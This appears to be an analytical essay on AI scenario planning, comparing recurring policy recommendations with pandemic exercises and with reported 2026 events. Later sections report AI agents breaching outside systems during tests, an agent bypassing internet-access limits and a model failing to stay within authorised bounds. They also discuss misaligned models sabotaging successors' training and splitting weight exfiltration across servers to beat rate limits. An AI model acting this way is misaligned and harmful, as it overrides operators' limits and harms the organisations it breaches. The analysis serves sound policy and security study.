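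One simple remedy is to ask for a count out of 100 instead of a percentage. When Tversky and Kahneman asked Canadian students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one, 65% of the students gave the second group a higher figure. Only 25% made this mistake when asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, and only 11% did when they first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. An analyst could likewise ask how many of 100 laboratories in Magma's position would lose their lead within the year, and how many would lose it through theft.

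Karnofsky accepts much of this criticism. He expects any nearcast to look silly in some respects with hindsight, and considers the method vastly inferior to good natural science. But he thinks the record of people reasoning about the distant future is inconclusive, partly because earlier futurists rarely attached probabilities to their predictions. He is also reluctant to judge any kind of thinking by its track record. He gives the example that we can predict the world will get warmer over the coming decades, even though we can't predict whether it will rain on a particular day a few weeks from now. A theme that recurs in many scenarios might be similarly predictable even if every scenario is wrong.

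The comparison is a little generous to AI strategists, who lack the well-tested physics and long temperature records that climate scientists have. But he is probably right that the record is inconclusive. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, examined predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. So specialist knowledge helps with some long-range questions. But the study covered things that change slowly and rarely, unlike the developments in the AI scenarios. Since the record is inconclusive, it isn't a reason to either trust or distrust scenarios.

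### Counting one opinion several times

Suppose five groups each recommend the same policy. Before reading their reports, a minister thinks the policy is as likely to be good as bad. She also thinks a group would recommend it 80% of the time if it is good and 40% of the time if it is bad, so each independent recommendation doubles the odds that it is good. Five raise the odds to 32 to 1, or about 97%. But if the other four groups took the idea from the first, she has only one independent recommendation and should be about 67% confident.

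When one analyst favors the same action in ten of her own scenarios, the ten results aren't independent evidence for it, because she may be wrong in the same way each time. If she overrates how competent governments are, asking the government for help will look good in all ten. This lack of independence wouldn't matter if her scenarios covered everything important and she judged each one correctly.

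Many of the published findings have common origins. Most of the crisis exercises came from RAND, and Intelligence Rising's lessons came from three facilitators who had spent years discussing their observations with each other.

In *AI Preparedness*, the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) set out to find policies that suit every future. It began with more than forty options inspired by its recent report on Europe and AGI and by other previous research. Evaluators rated each option for urgency, political tractability, difficulty and performance in CFG's five scenarios, and each evaluator chose a top ten. This process narrowed the list to twenty options. CFG flagged an option as potentially controversial if three or more evaluators saw a serious risk in some scenario.

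This procedure is more careful than most, but it could only select from ideas the centre already had. One of the six most urgent options is a unified European capital market, which would let money move more easily to AI companies and other technology firms. Two well-known reports on the European economy had already identified the weaknesses it addresses. CFG considers the market critical if a few companies dominate AI or if America and China race, and still valuable, though less urgent, if progress slows. CFG may be right about all of this, but most proposals that make Europe richer will look useful in any scenario about AI, so passing the test in all five scenarios is little evidence that this one is a good response to AI in particular.

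The best example of independent agreement comes from the essay by the *AI 2027* and normal-technology camps. Both want governments to require developers to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors to test systems during and after training. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They agree that nobody should rely on alignment as the only defence or let current AI systems control critical infrastructure. Since the two camps disagree about whether AI will soon transform the world, a shared mistake about that question can't explain their agreement.

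A critic's support for a policy is stronger evidence than a colleague's. Suppose the minister thinks that the normal-technology camp would endorse a bad idea popular with the other camp only 10% of the time, and a good one 80% of the time. A single endorsement then multiplies the odds that the idea is good by eight, as much as three independent recommendations of the earlier kind. *AI is not normal technology* provides a smaller example of support from a critic. It suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct precisely because AI is *not* normal, since slowing down one's defences is then even more dangerous.

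The joint essay has its own limits as evidence, because its authors did not arrive at the list separately. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft from conversations with them. They also set out to describe what they had in common, and agreement is easier to find when nobody has to give anything up for it. The essay grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025 where three of the authors had been looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and according to Asterisk, they were all quite surprised to find none. That is a stronger sign of agreement, but the search concerned near-term disagreements. An analyst would learn more by asking each camp separately which policies it would fund from a limited budget.

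### One word for several actions

Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that good futures almost always require coordination between actors who have strong incentives to compete. "Coordination" and "security" each cover several actions that differ in who would do what, and by when, so neither should be counted as a single recurring action. The table uses actions from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, CFG and Karnofsky.

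| Label | Who | Does what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coordination** | Governments with opposed ideologies | Guarantee each other's autonomy | Before anyone builds transformative AI |
| **Coordination** | Laboratories and governments | Contribute to shared safety research | While development continues |
| **Coordination** | One government | Nationalises its AI companies or forms partnerships with them | Before they race out of its control |
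| **Coordination** | European governments | Form a coalition with Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India | Over several years |
| **Security** | An AI laboratory | Protects its model weights | Before it trains a model worth stealing |
| **Security** | Operators of critical infrastructure | Use AI to defend their networks | As soon as possible |
| **Security** | Researchers with public money | Make models harder to misuse, so that open release is safer | As soon as possible |
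| **Security** | European governments | Build a high-security data centre | Start now, since it takes years |

Some of these actions conflict. If the American government took over the country's AI companies to beat China, it would coordinate them but make a deal with China harder. Suppose a treaty helps in one scenario, nationalisation in another, and a coalition of middle-sized countries in a third. An analyst who labels all three actions "coordination" will find that coordination helps in every scenario, although each action helps in only one.

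The "security" actions conflict less, but they protect different people and come out of different budgets. A laboratory could spend heavily on securing its weights without making any hospital safer. A government that builds a data centre because security comes up in every scenario may do nothing about the thefts that gave Karnofsky the idea.

Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, so a planner cannot be expected to name a date for an action. She can meet the test by naming a condition instead, such as "before the laboratory trains a model that could automate its own research". A broad label can also lead to a narrower action that the scenarios share. CFG proposes that Europe develop verification tools such as hardware tracking and tamper-evident records. Two governments could use these to check a treaty, and an auditor might use them to check a company. The treaty and the audit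 are different actions, but they need much of the same equipment.

"Resilience" needs the same treatment. Kapoor and Narayanan give specific measures, such as extending rewards for finding software flaws beyond technology companies' products. But resilience depends on many people acting, and it is easy to support a policy when somebody else has to carry it out. CFG does better because it names who would implement each of its options and rates how hard that would be. For example, it assigns the capital market to the European Commission and the member states together, and rates its urgency and difficulty as high and its political tractability as low.

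CFG also warns against picking individual options from its list, because many of them depend on others. For example, a jointly governed European AI institution needs computing power that another option would supply. The centre says that carrying out only part of the list may not bring even part of the benefit. This weakens its claim that the options are robust, because European governments will almost certainly adopt some of the twenty and neglect others. The most important scenario for each option is therefore one in which several of the others are never adopted. Karnofsky's playbook is easier to defend here, because each action in it might help even if the rest fail.

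### Precautions that make the danger likelier

A government's choice of action may affect which scenario occurs. A table that scores each action in each scenario leaves this effect out. An action can therefore score at least as well as the alternative in every scenario and still be a mistake, because it makes a worse scenario more likely.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of an international race, which would do 10 units of harm, and no harm otherwise. The expected harm is 2. A precaution would reduce the harm of a race to 7 and do no harm if there is no race, so it is at least as good as doing nothing in either scenario. But if rivals see the precaution as preparation for a race, and the chance of one rises to 30% as a result, the expected harm becomes 2.1. The precaution is worth taking only if it leaves the chance of a race below 2/7, or about 29%. Regret calculations don't show this, because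 they don't include the probabilities of the scenarios.

Writing about races could itself have such an effect. Someone who reads about Chinese spies stealing an American model may conclude that America should slow down and guard its laboratories, or that it should speed up before a theft happens. Some participants in RAND's Two Moonshots wanted America to speed up, but they may have held that view before taking part.

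Intelligence Rising provides some evidence in the other direction, since running it left the facilitators more afraid of races. But they already worried about AI risk, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that one purpose of the game is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. Players who see racers destroy the world will probably draw a different lesson than officials whose briefing opens with a rival's secret programme. Organisers could test this by randomly assigning half the participants to each opening and asking everyone, before and after the exercise, whether their country should go faster. Until someone does this, the claim that race scenarios encourage racing is plausible but unproven, and their writers should at least avoid making the race look easy to win.

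A badly designed security programme could bring about one of the scenarios it was meant to prevent. A laboratory that guards its weights well may also restrict who knows what its models can do. Employees then have less to report, outside researchers cannot test the laboratory's claims, and rivals have to guess what its models can do. The two camps in Asterisk's essay agree that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, because secrecy would obstruct oversight and coordination that might be necessary.

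A laboratory can avoid this by deciding separately what to protect and what to make public. According to Asterisk, both camps want the public to learn quickly about the latest trends in capability, the rules companies try to instil in their models, the alignment and control techniques they use, and relevant safety incidents and test results. Once someone has checked the technical details, a company can publish nearly all of this without releasing its weights. The recurring action should therefore be "protect the weights and report the capabilities", because a laboratory told only to "improve security" could easily do the first without the second.

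Kapoor and Narayanan describe another way for a precaution to backfire. If a government's main defence is to keep powerful AI in a few hands, it may neglect the defences it will need when the technology spreads, and the damage will be greater. They also recall the American government's attempts to restrict encryption, which it thought would help criminals. It imposed export controls, proposed guaranteeing itself access to private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the policy had succeeded, it would have weakened everyone's defences against the criminals the government feared.

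This example is a good reason to ask, for any precaution, who else relies on the thing it restricts. It does not show that protecting model weights is a mistake, because encryption protects whoever uses it, while a stolen model mostly helps the thief.

### What recurrence can justify

Even if all these objections hold, when an action recurs across scenarios, people should examine it before others and take any early steps that need few resources and are easy to reverse. This does not require a complete set of scenarios or perfect judgment, because a mistake would do little damage. Those examining the action should also specify who would take it, and ask a critic for a scenario in which it does harm.

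The weak conclusion is still a reason for a government to act before it knows which scenario it is in. But it does not support irreversible steps, such as releasing a powerful model or attacking another country's data centre, however many scenarios they appear in.

*Radical Optionality* similarly argues that governments should build the capacity to respond to a broad range of scenarios. It assumes that there is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, that there is profound uncertainty about what it will do, and that a technology with such implications for national security will inevitably need some government oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slower change but want much of the same capacity, so this recommendation depends less on the ten-year date than *Radical Optionality* suggests.

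Recurrence can justify an expensive commitment only under stricter conditions. The scenarios should include one written by somebody who rejects their usual assumptions. People with opposed views should have reached the recommendation separately, or at least have tried to refute it. Somebody should be able to state who will act and by when, and there should be an answer to the most plausible way the action could backfire. Here is a rough assessment of four candidates:

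| Action | If AI is a normal technology | Do both camps support it? | Who acts | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Government experts who can test models** | Useful | Yes | A government agency | They may depend on the companies they test |
| **Reports to the public and auditors** | Useful | Yes | Developers, under a legal duty | Careless rivals may learn from the details |
| **Protecting model weights** | Useful, but open models soon catch up | Not among their joint points | Each laboratory | Dangerous progress may become easier to hide |
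| **Limiting who may build or release powerful AI** | Harmful, according to Narayanan and Kapoor | No | Governments | Power becomes concentrated |

Building AI expertise in government comes closest to meeting the conditions. Participants in the crisis exercises wanted it, both camps want it, and CFG lists hiring AI experts at close to industry pay as a prerequisite for its other options. The people making these recommendations read one another's work, so they are not fully independent, but they disagree about enough other things that a shared error is less likely. The government would still have to decide how many experts it needs and what they will have the authority to inspect.

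The case for protecting model weights depends less on agreement across scenarios than on how long strong defences take to build. A laboratory that sees a serious chance of training its virtual scientist within that time has to start now, even if most of the other scenarios are wrong. A laboratory that expects decades of normal technology can reasonably begin with the protection any company would give its most valuable product, and decide in advance what evidence would justify stronger defences.

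## What laboratories and governments did with such findings

People in the AI exercises asked for experts, channels and off-switches. People in pandemic exercises had asked for masks, hospital beds and a clear chain of command for years before 2020, when everyone could see which of these their governments had provided. Two of the pandemic exercises, the British government's Exercise Cygnus in October 2016 and the American government's Crimson Contagion in 2019, are especially useful for judging whether findings lead to action.

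### Exercise Cygnus

Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) describes a three-day exercise involving more than 950 people from government departments, the health services, local emergency groups and six prisons. Most stayed at their usual workplaces and phoned or emailed one another, while ministers attended simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. The scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic, when the vaccine was on order but had not arrived. The pandemic would affect up to half the population and kill between 200,000 and 400,000 people.

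Public Health England concluded that Britain had a sound command structure, but that its plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Nobody had an overview of the plans. The 2011 national strategy mentioned organisations that no longer existed, and some procedures were remembered only by people who had dealt with swine flu in 2009. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted that social care could cope with them. Participants also made decisions about mass burials and rationing treatment without evidence of how the public would react.

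These problems led to 22 lessons, most of them specific enough to act on. The government had more than three years to do so before Covid-19 arrived.

### What became of the 22 lessons

According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, a ministerial committee met in February 2017 to discuss pandemic influenza, which Theresa May, then prime minister, called the greatest risk the country faced. The ministers agreed that the government should study more radical ways to control transmission, plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and consider asking people in non-essential jobs to stay at home. Nobody at the meeting mentioned the main conclusion of Exercise Cygnus, that the country was not ready.

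A new board took charge of the work in March 2017, but its plan left out all three ideas the ministers had agreed on. The ministerial committee never met again, and the board did not meet for a year from November 2018. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that he found the board's existence reassuring because it suggested that everything was being dealt with.

| Task | State in January 2020 |
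|---|---|
| Draft a pandemic bill | Complete |
| Prepare for a large number of deaths | Partly complete |
| Plan extra capacity in health and social care | Incomplete |
| Revise the 2011 strategy | Incomplete |
| Study stay-at-home advice and more radical measures | Never in the work plan |

In June 2020, several months into the pandemic, work on 14 of the 22 lessons was still incomplete. Many officials blamed Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, which took staff away from pandemic work. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry did not accept this as the whole explanation, because the board had already missed its first deadline, in early 2018. The inquiry also blamed bureaucracy, rapid staff turnover and a lack of openness.

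The pattern in the table is to be expected, because a small team can draft a bill, but extra beds and carers require money and the cooperation of many organisations. Anyone comparing preparations should therefore multiply each one's benefit by the chance that it will be finished. A preparation that adds 3 points in every scenario, but has the same 8-in-22 chance of being finished as a Cygnus lesson, is worth about 1.1 points. One that adds 2 points and has an 80% chance of being finished is worth 1.6.

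Yellowhammer also did some good. Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, said it had made Britain "match fit" for the pandemic because the government had recruited about 15,000 people whom it could move to other work. Officials had also learned more about supply chains and built up stocks of critical medicines. Dowden had a reason to describe Yellowhammer favourably, but if he is even partly right, having staff who can change jobs quickly is a common action point that could be found without a pandemic exercise.

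### The combination nobody tried

Britain had also rehearsed for a coronavirus. In Exercise Alice, in February 2016, health officials faced a simulated outbreak of MERS that grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases, with about 650 possible contacts. They discussed how South Korea had quarantined some 17,000 people the year before. Two of their 12 recommended actions were to write a briefing paper on South Korea and to compare the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. Nobody was assigned any of the 12, and officials never finished either of those two.

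Cygnus simulated an influenza pandemic, and Alice simulated a small coronavirus outbreak. Neither covered a coronavirus pandemic, which is what Covid-19 was. A two-by-two grid of disease type and outbreak size would have shown this gap in a few minutes. The inquiry complains that nobody at the health department or Public Health England looked at the two exercises together and asked how Britain might stop a new disease that could cause a pandemic. The gap is easier to see in hindsight, since any set of exercises leaves many gaps. But this one deserved more attention than most, because the World Health Organization had been warning about coronaviruses and, from 2018, about an unknown "Disease X".

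Cygnus started in week seven, so its players also had no chance to stop the virus before it spread. No British exercise before 2020 rehearsed mass testing, large-scale contact tracing or a lockdown.

Exercises between 2003 and 2016 repeatedly raised the need for testing, tracing, isolation, spare hospital capacity and border controls. Any count of the action points that the exercises had in common would have included these measures, but repeating them did not get them carried out. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that officials had come to treat exercises and reports as ends in themselves, and that people who could have used the results often did not see them. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the report on Exercise Cygnus only after another body went to court in 2020, and did not learn of Exercise Alice until 2022.

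The inquiry recommends that governments publish the findings of each exercise within three months and an action plan within six. The plan should state each step and who will take it. It also recommends that outside experts challenge the design of exercises by asking "what if" questions, much as a critic does in scenario scrutiny.

### Crimson Contagion

The American exercise was larger. The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) lists 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals among the participants. For four days in August 2019, they responded to a simulated outbreak of a new strain of bird flu that spread easily between people. Political Wire (2020), quoting the New York Times, gives the scenario's expected toll as 110 million Americans ill, 7.7 million in hospital and 586,000 dead.

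The health department was supposed to lead the response, but it could not assign tasks to other departments. It also lacked the more than $10 billion it would have needed at once for vaccines and other supplies, and an influenza pandemic did not count as a major disaster under the law that releases emergency funds. American factories could not make enough masks, needles or drugs, and every other country would be trying to buy them too. States were unsure whom to ask for supplies and did not understand why the federal government refused some of their requests. A few things went well, such as video meetings.

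All these weaknesses mattered a few months later. The New York Times reported, according to HuffPost, that the Trump administration had done little about many of the lessons. That is true, but the government had only about five months to act, and HHS dated its report January 2020. When auditors asked what the department had done about the findings, officials said they had been too busy responding to Covid-19.

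The previous ten years are a fairer test. *Biodefense* (2021), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, counts 74 exercises between 2009 and 2019 that involved several federal agencies and a biological threat. The auditors read 19 reports on exercises and real outbreaks and found 155 problems that involved more than one department. Of these, 106 concerned coordination or information sharing, and similar problems reappeared in 2020. The departments had no routine for studying their results together, so they could find the same weakness in one exercise after another.

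GAO also gives some evidence that exercises help. Crimson Contagion tested a pandemic plan and showed that it did not explain how the government would organise itself under the health department. In March 2020, officials adapted the plan and added options for the emergency agency FEMA to take a leading role. They may have made the change because of the exercise, or because the problem had become obvious by then. Homeland security officials told GAO that preparedness had improved steadily since 2009 thanks to exercises and real outbreaks, though they were assessing their own work.

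### What Karnofsky thought one laboratory could do

The British government completed its draft bill largely because it did not have to wait for anyone else. Karnofsky was similarly interested in what one AI laboratory can do by itself. When 80,000 Hours interviewed him in July 2025, he had been at Anthropic for about six months, advising it on how to prepare for the risks of advanced AI. Much of his work concerned the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it wants in place as its models become more capable. He pointed out that he was not neutral, since he is married to Anthropic's president and has a large financial stake in the company.

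He described three ways for a laboratory to reduce risk. It can develop safety measures that are cheap enough for its rivals to adopt. It can attract recruits and customers by being responsible, so that rivals have to compete with it on safety. And it can study its own models closely and publish what it finds, which is useful even if no rival changes anything. All three work better if the laboratory has some of the most powerful or popular models, so, like Magma, it has to stay among the leading developers.

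Karnofsky saw little value in Anthropic leaving the AI race. He thought many people in AI did not believe in the danger and would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out. He expected progress to slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his worries avoided AI companies. He would have preferred an industry-wide pause until developers could make a strong case that their next step was safe, but he did not think one company's example would lead to one.

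This is a more modest programme than the one in Karnofsky's 2022 nearcast, where Magma could delay for at least six months and had an international agency to help it. He explained the change to Wiblin, his interviewer, with an example from animal welfare. Campaigners spent years trying to persuade people to become vegan or governments to ban factory farming. They did much better when they asked individual companies to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs, which cost the companies little. Karnofsky guessed that companies had kept about half of these pledges, perhaps more. The campaign improved conditions, though they were still not good, and he was content with a similar goal for AI companies. But he saw no way to reach low risk without government rules that applied to everyone.

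### Pausing

In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

In the waiting model, a close rival is a reason to hurry only if it is more dangerous than the leader, and the size of the lead is not evidence of that. The leading American companies are only about two months apart, so Anthropic might rarely have enough of a lead to pause under its new policy.

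Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests that it had set up wrongly. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) describes a two-week pause in the training that prepares OpenAI's latest models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic announced that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused the riskier parts of its training for several weeks.

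In September, OpenAI went further and stopped most remaining training and testing of its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had also abandoned a model release planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

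Scenario writers had foreseen the need to pause, and Anthropic had prepared for it with a written pledge. But Anthropic withdrew the pledge before the incidents, and the pauses came only after them. Nobody appears to have credited a scenario exercise with prompting the pauses. The August pauses lasted weeks. That is close to the one month that people at Kokotajlo's talk expected a leading company to give up, but far short of the year that Karnofsky's laboratory needs.

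Still, this record is better than the one from Intelligence Rising, in which no team with a transformative system ready ever held back from deploying it. The comparison is slightly unfair to the players, though, because OpenAI's models are not yet transformative, and a company might find it much harder to shelve a model that could automate most of science.

### Agreements and outside monitors

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step whether or not anyone else did. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Sam Altman agreed and promised OpenAI would match the commitment, while Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right".

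Karnofsky had told 80,000 Hours a year earlier that he would be very surprised if people like Musk or Mark Zuckerberg secretly wished they could slow down. He seems to have been right about Zuckerberg, who soon suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown. Musk's post is weak evidence against him, because endorsing an essay requires no sacrifice. A better test would be whether xAI lets outside evaluators in.

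Evaluators who work inside a laboratory might see models that the company uses only internally, which could fill a gap that worried Kwon and Casper. They could also do part of the job of IAIA, Karnofsky's imaginary monitoring agency, without waiting for a treaty. Their value will depend on what they can look at and whom they can tell. If they may report only to the company's managers, rivals will learn nothing that helps them trust the company.

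Later that month, six companies and President Trump signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The Associated Press describes it as self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

The cage-free pledges show what such an accord might achieve. Each egg buyer that keeps its word helps some hens, and each AI company that keeps a promise to hire a serious auditor makes the public safer from that company, even if only half the companies do so. But a single company that breaks a promise to slow down can restart the race. If each of six companies had an independent 50% chance of keeping that promise, the chance that all six would keep it would be 0.5⁶, or less than 2%. The accord consists mainly of promises like the one about auditors,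 so it can do some good even if several companies neglect it, but Amodei's second step requires a promise to slow down.

The companies promised outside audits, one of the few measures that both the *AI 2027* and normal-technology camps supported, and one that critics had already examined. By early October 2026, the companies had had little time to act on that promise. The accord came two months after the first incidents became public, and those incidents are a more likely cause than any scenario exercise.

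### Telling governments

In September 2026, the Australian broadcaster SBS News reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had revealed another breach, in which an OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system (*OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*). Australia learned of the breach only after a delay.

Participants in RAND's exercises had asked for standing channels to AI companies, but in most of those exercises the government had some leverage over the company, either because it provided funding or because the company was American, and Australia had neither kind. A country without a leading laboratory needs an arrangement with foreign companies whose agents might enter its systems. This would be among the easiest preparations to make, since it requires little more than a contact who is always available and a rule about how quickly the company must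 call.

America and China have made more progress. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that, after a summit between their presidents, the two governments had agreed to a channel for AI incidents and regular talks, with the next exchange due by November. All four groups in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had wanted a private channel to Beijing about rogue AI. RAND published this finding in 2025, so American officials may have known about it, but they could as easily have taken the idea from the hotline that America and the Soviet Union set up after the Cuban missile crisis.

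Even after agreeing to have a channel, American and Chinese officials still have to decide which incidents to report and what evidence to share. If America reported every breach by an American model, it would also show China how well the model can hack. A trial with an invented incident would let both governments find such problems before they have a real incident to discuss.

### Protecting model weights

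Karnofsky's scenarios had drawn his attention to the security of model weights by 2019, and in 2025 he was helping Anthropic plan it. The company had to decide how secure to be, by when, and what to give up for it, which was often productivity, since employees had to work around restrictions. He said Anthropic had recently limited how fast data can leave its network, so that a thief would need longer to copy a model and would be more likely to be caught.

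A limit on data transfers slows a thief more if it covers the whole network than if it applies to each server separately. If the file is 1,000 gigabytes and the limit for the whole network is 10 gigabytes an hour, a thief would need 100 hours, or just over four days. If the same limit applied to each server, a thief could do what the spies do in *AI 2027* and take 4% of the file from each of 25 servers. Each piece would be 40 gigabytes, so the theft would take four hours.

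By 2025 Karnofsky had come to think that sabotage might be a greater danger than theft. Someone could secretly train a laboratory's model to serve another party, or a misaligned model could interfere with the training of its successors. Keeping outsiders out does little against an employee, or an AI agent, that already has permission to change the training data. The laboratory also has to record who changed what and check the finished model for hidden loyalties. The two problems overlap, but a company that assessed only its defences against theft would overestimate its security.

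If strong defences take five years of research and development, as the outside assessment said they could, a laboratory that began the work when Karnofsky gave his interview would still not finish until mid-2030. People saw early that security needed action and have partly prepared, but the work is not complete.

It also has the clearest link to scenario work, because Karnofsky found it in his own scenarios and then worked on it himself. He stayed with this main finding for more than six years, whereas the British boards that took over the lessons of Cygnus changed staff often and gradually forgot why the work mattered. That is encouraging for small exercises by people who intend to act on the results, but it is only one example, and Karnofsky is the source for most of it.

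### What the AI exercises missed

In Robot Insurgency, the American government spends a week without knowing that AI agents are behind the attack. Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible on 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

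RAND's scenario was right about the delay. As a remedy, its participants wanted the government to get better at tracing attacks, but in July the most useful evidence was in the developer's records of its agents' activity. A rule requiring laboratories to keep such records and search them as soon as anyone reports an attack might have saved several days, and it would have needed no new government investigators.

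The exercises also included few incidents that began during safety testing. Robot Insurgency has misbehaving agents that nobody can trace to a company, and Two Moonshots has a known company whose model does not misbehave. Neither covered the combination seen in the breaches of 2026, a known company with a misbehaving model. Britain left a similar gap between its exercises Cygnus and Alice. The Institute for Security and Technology's exercise came closest to covering that combination, but its first warning came from intelligence agencies. Hugging Face disclosed the real attack itself, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved.

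RAND built its scenarios around a single emergency serious enough to convene the president's advisers. The incidents of 2026 were smaller and kept happening, and companies made most of the decisions about what to stop. This is closer to Karnofsky's worry that a real laboratory might face a long series of modest choices instead of one enormous one. An exercise could reproduce this pattern by giving players a minor breach every round, along with a commercial reason to continue, and counting how many breaches occur before they stop.
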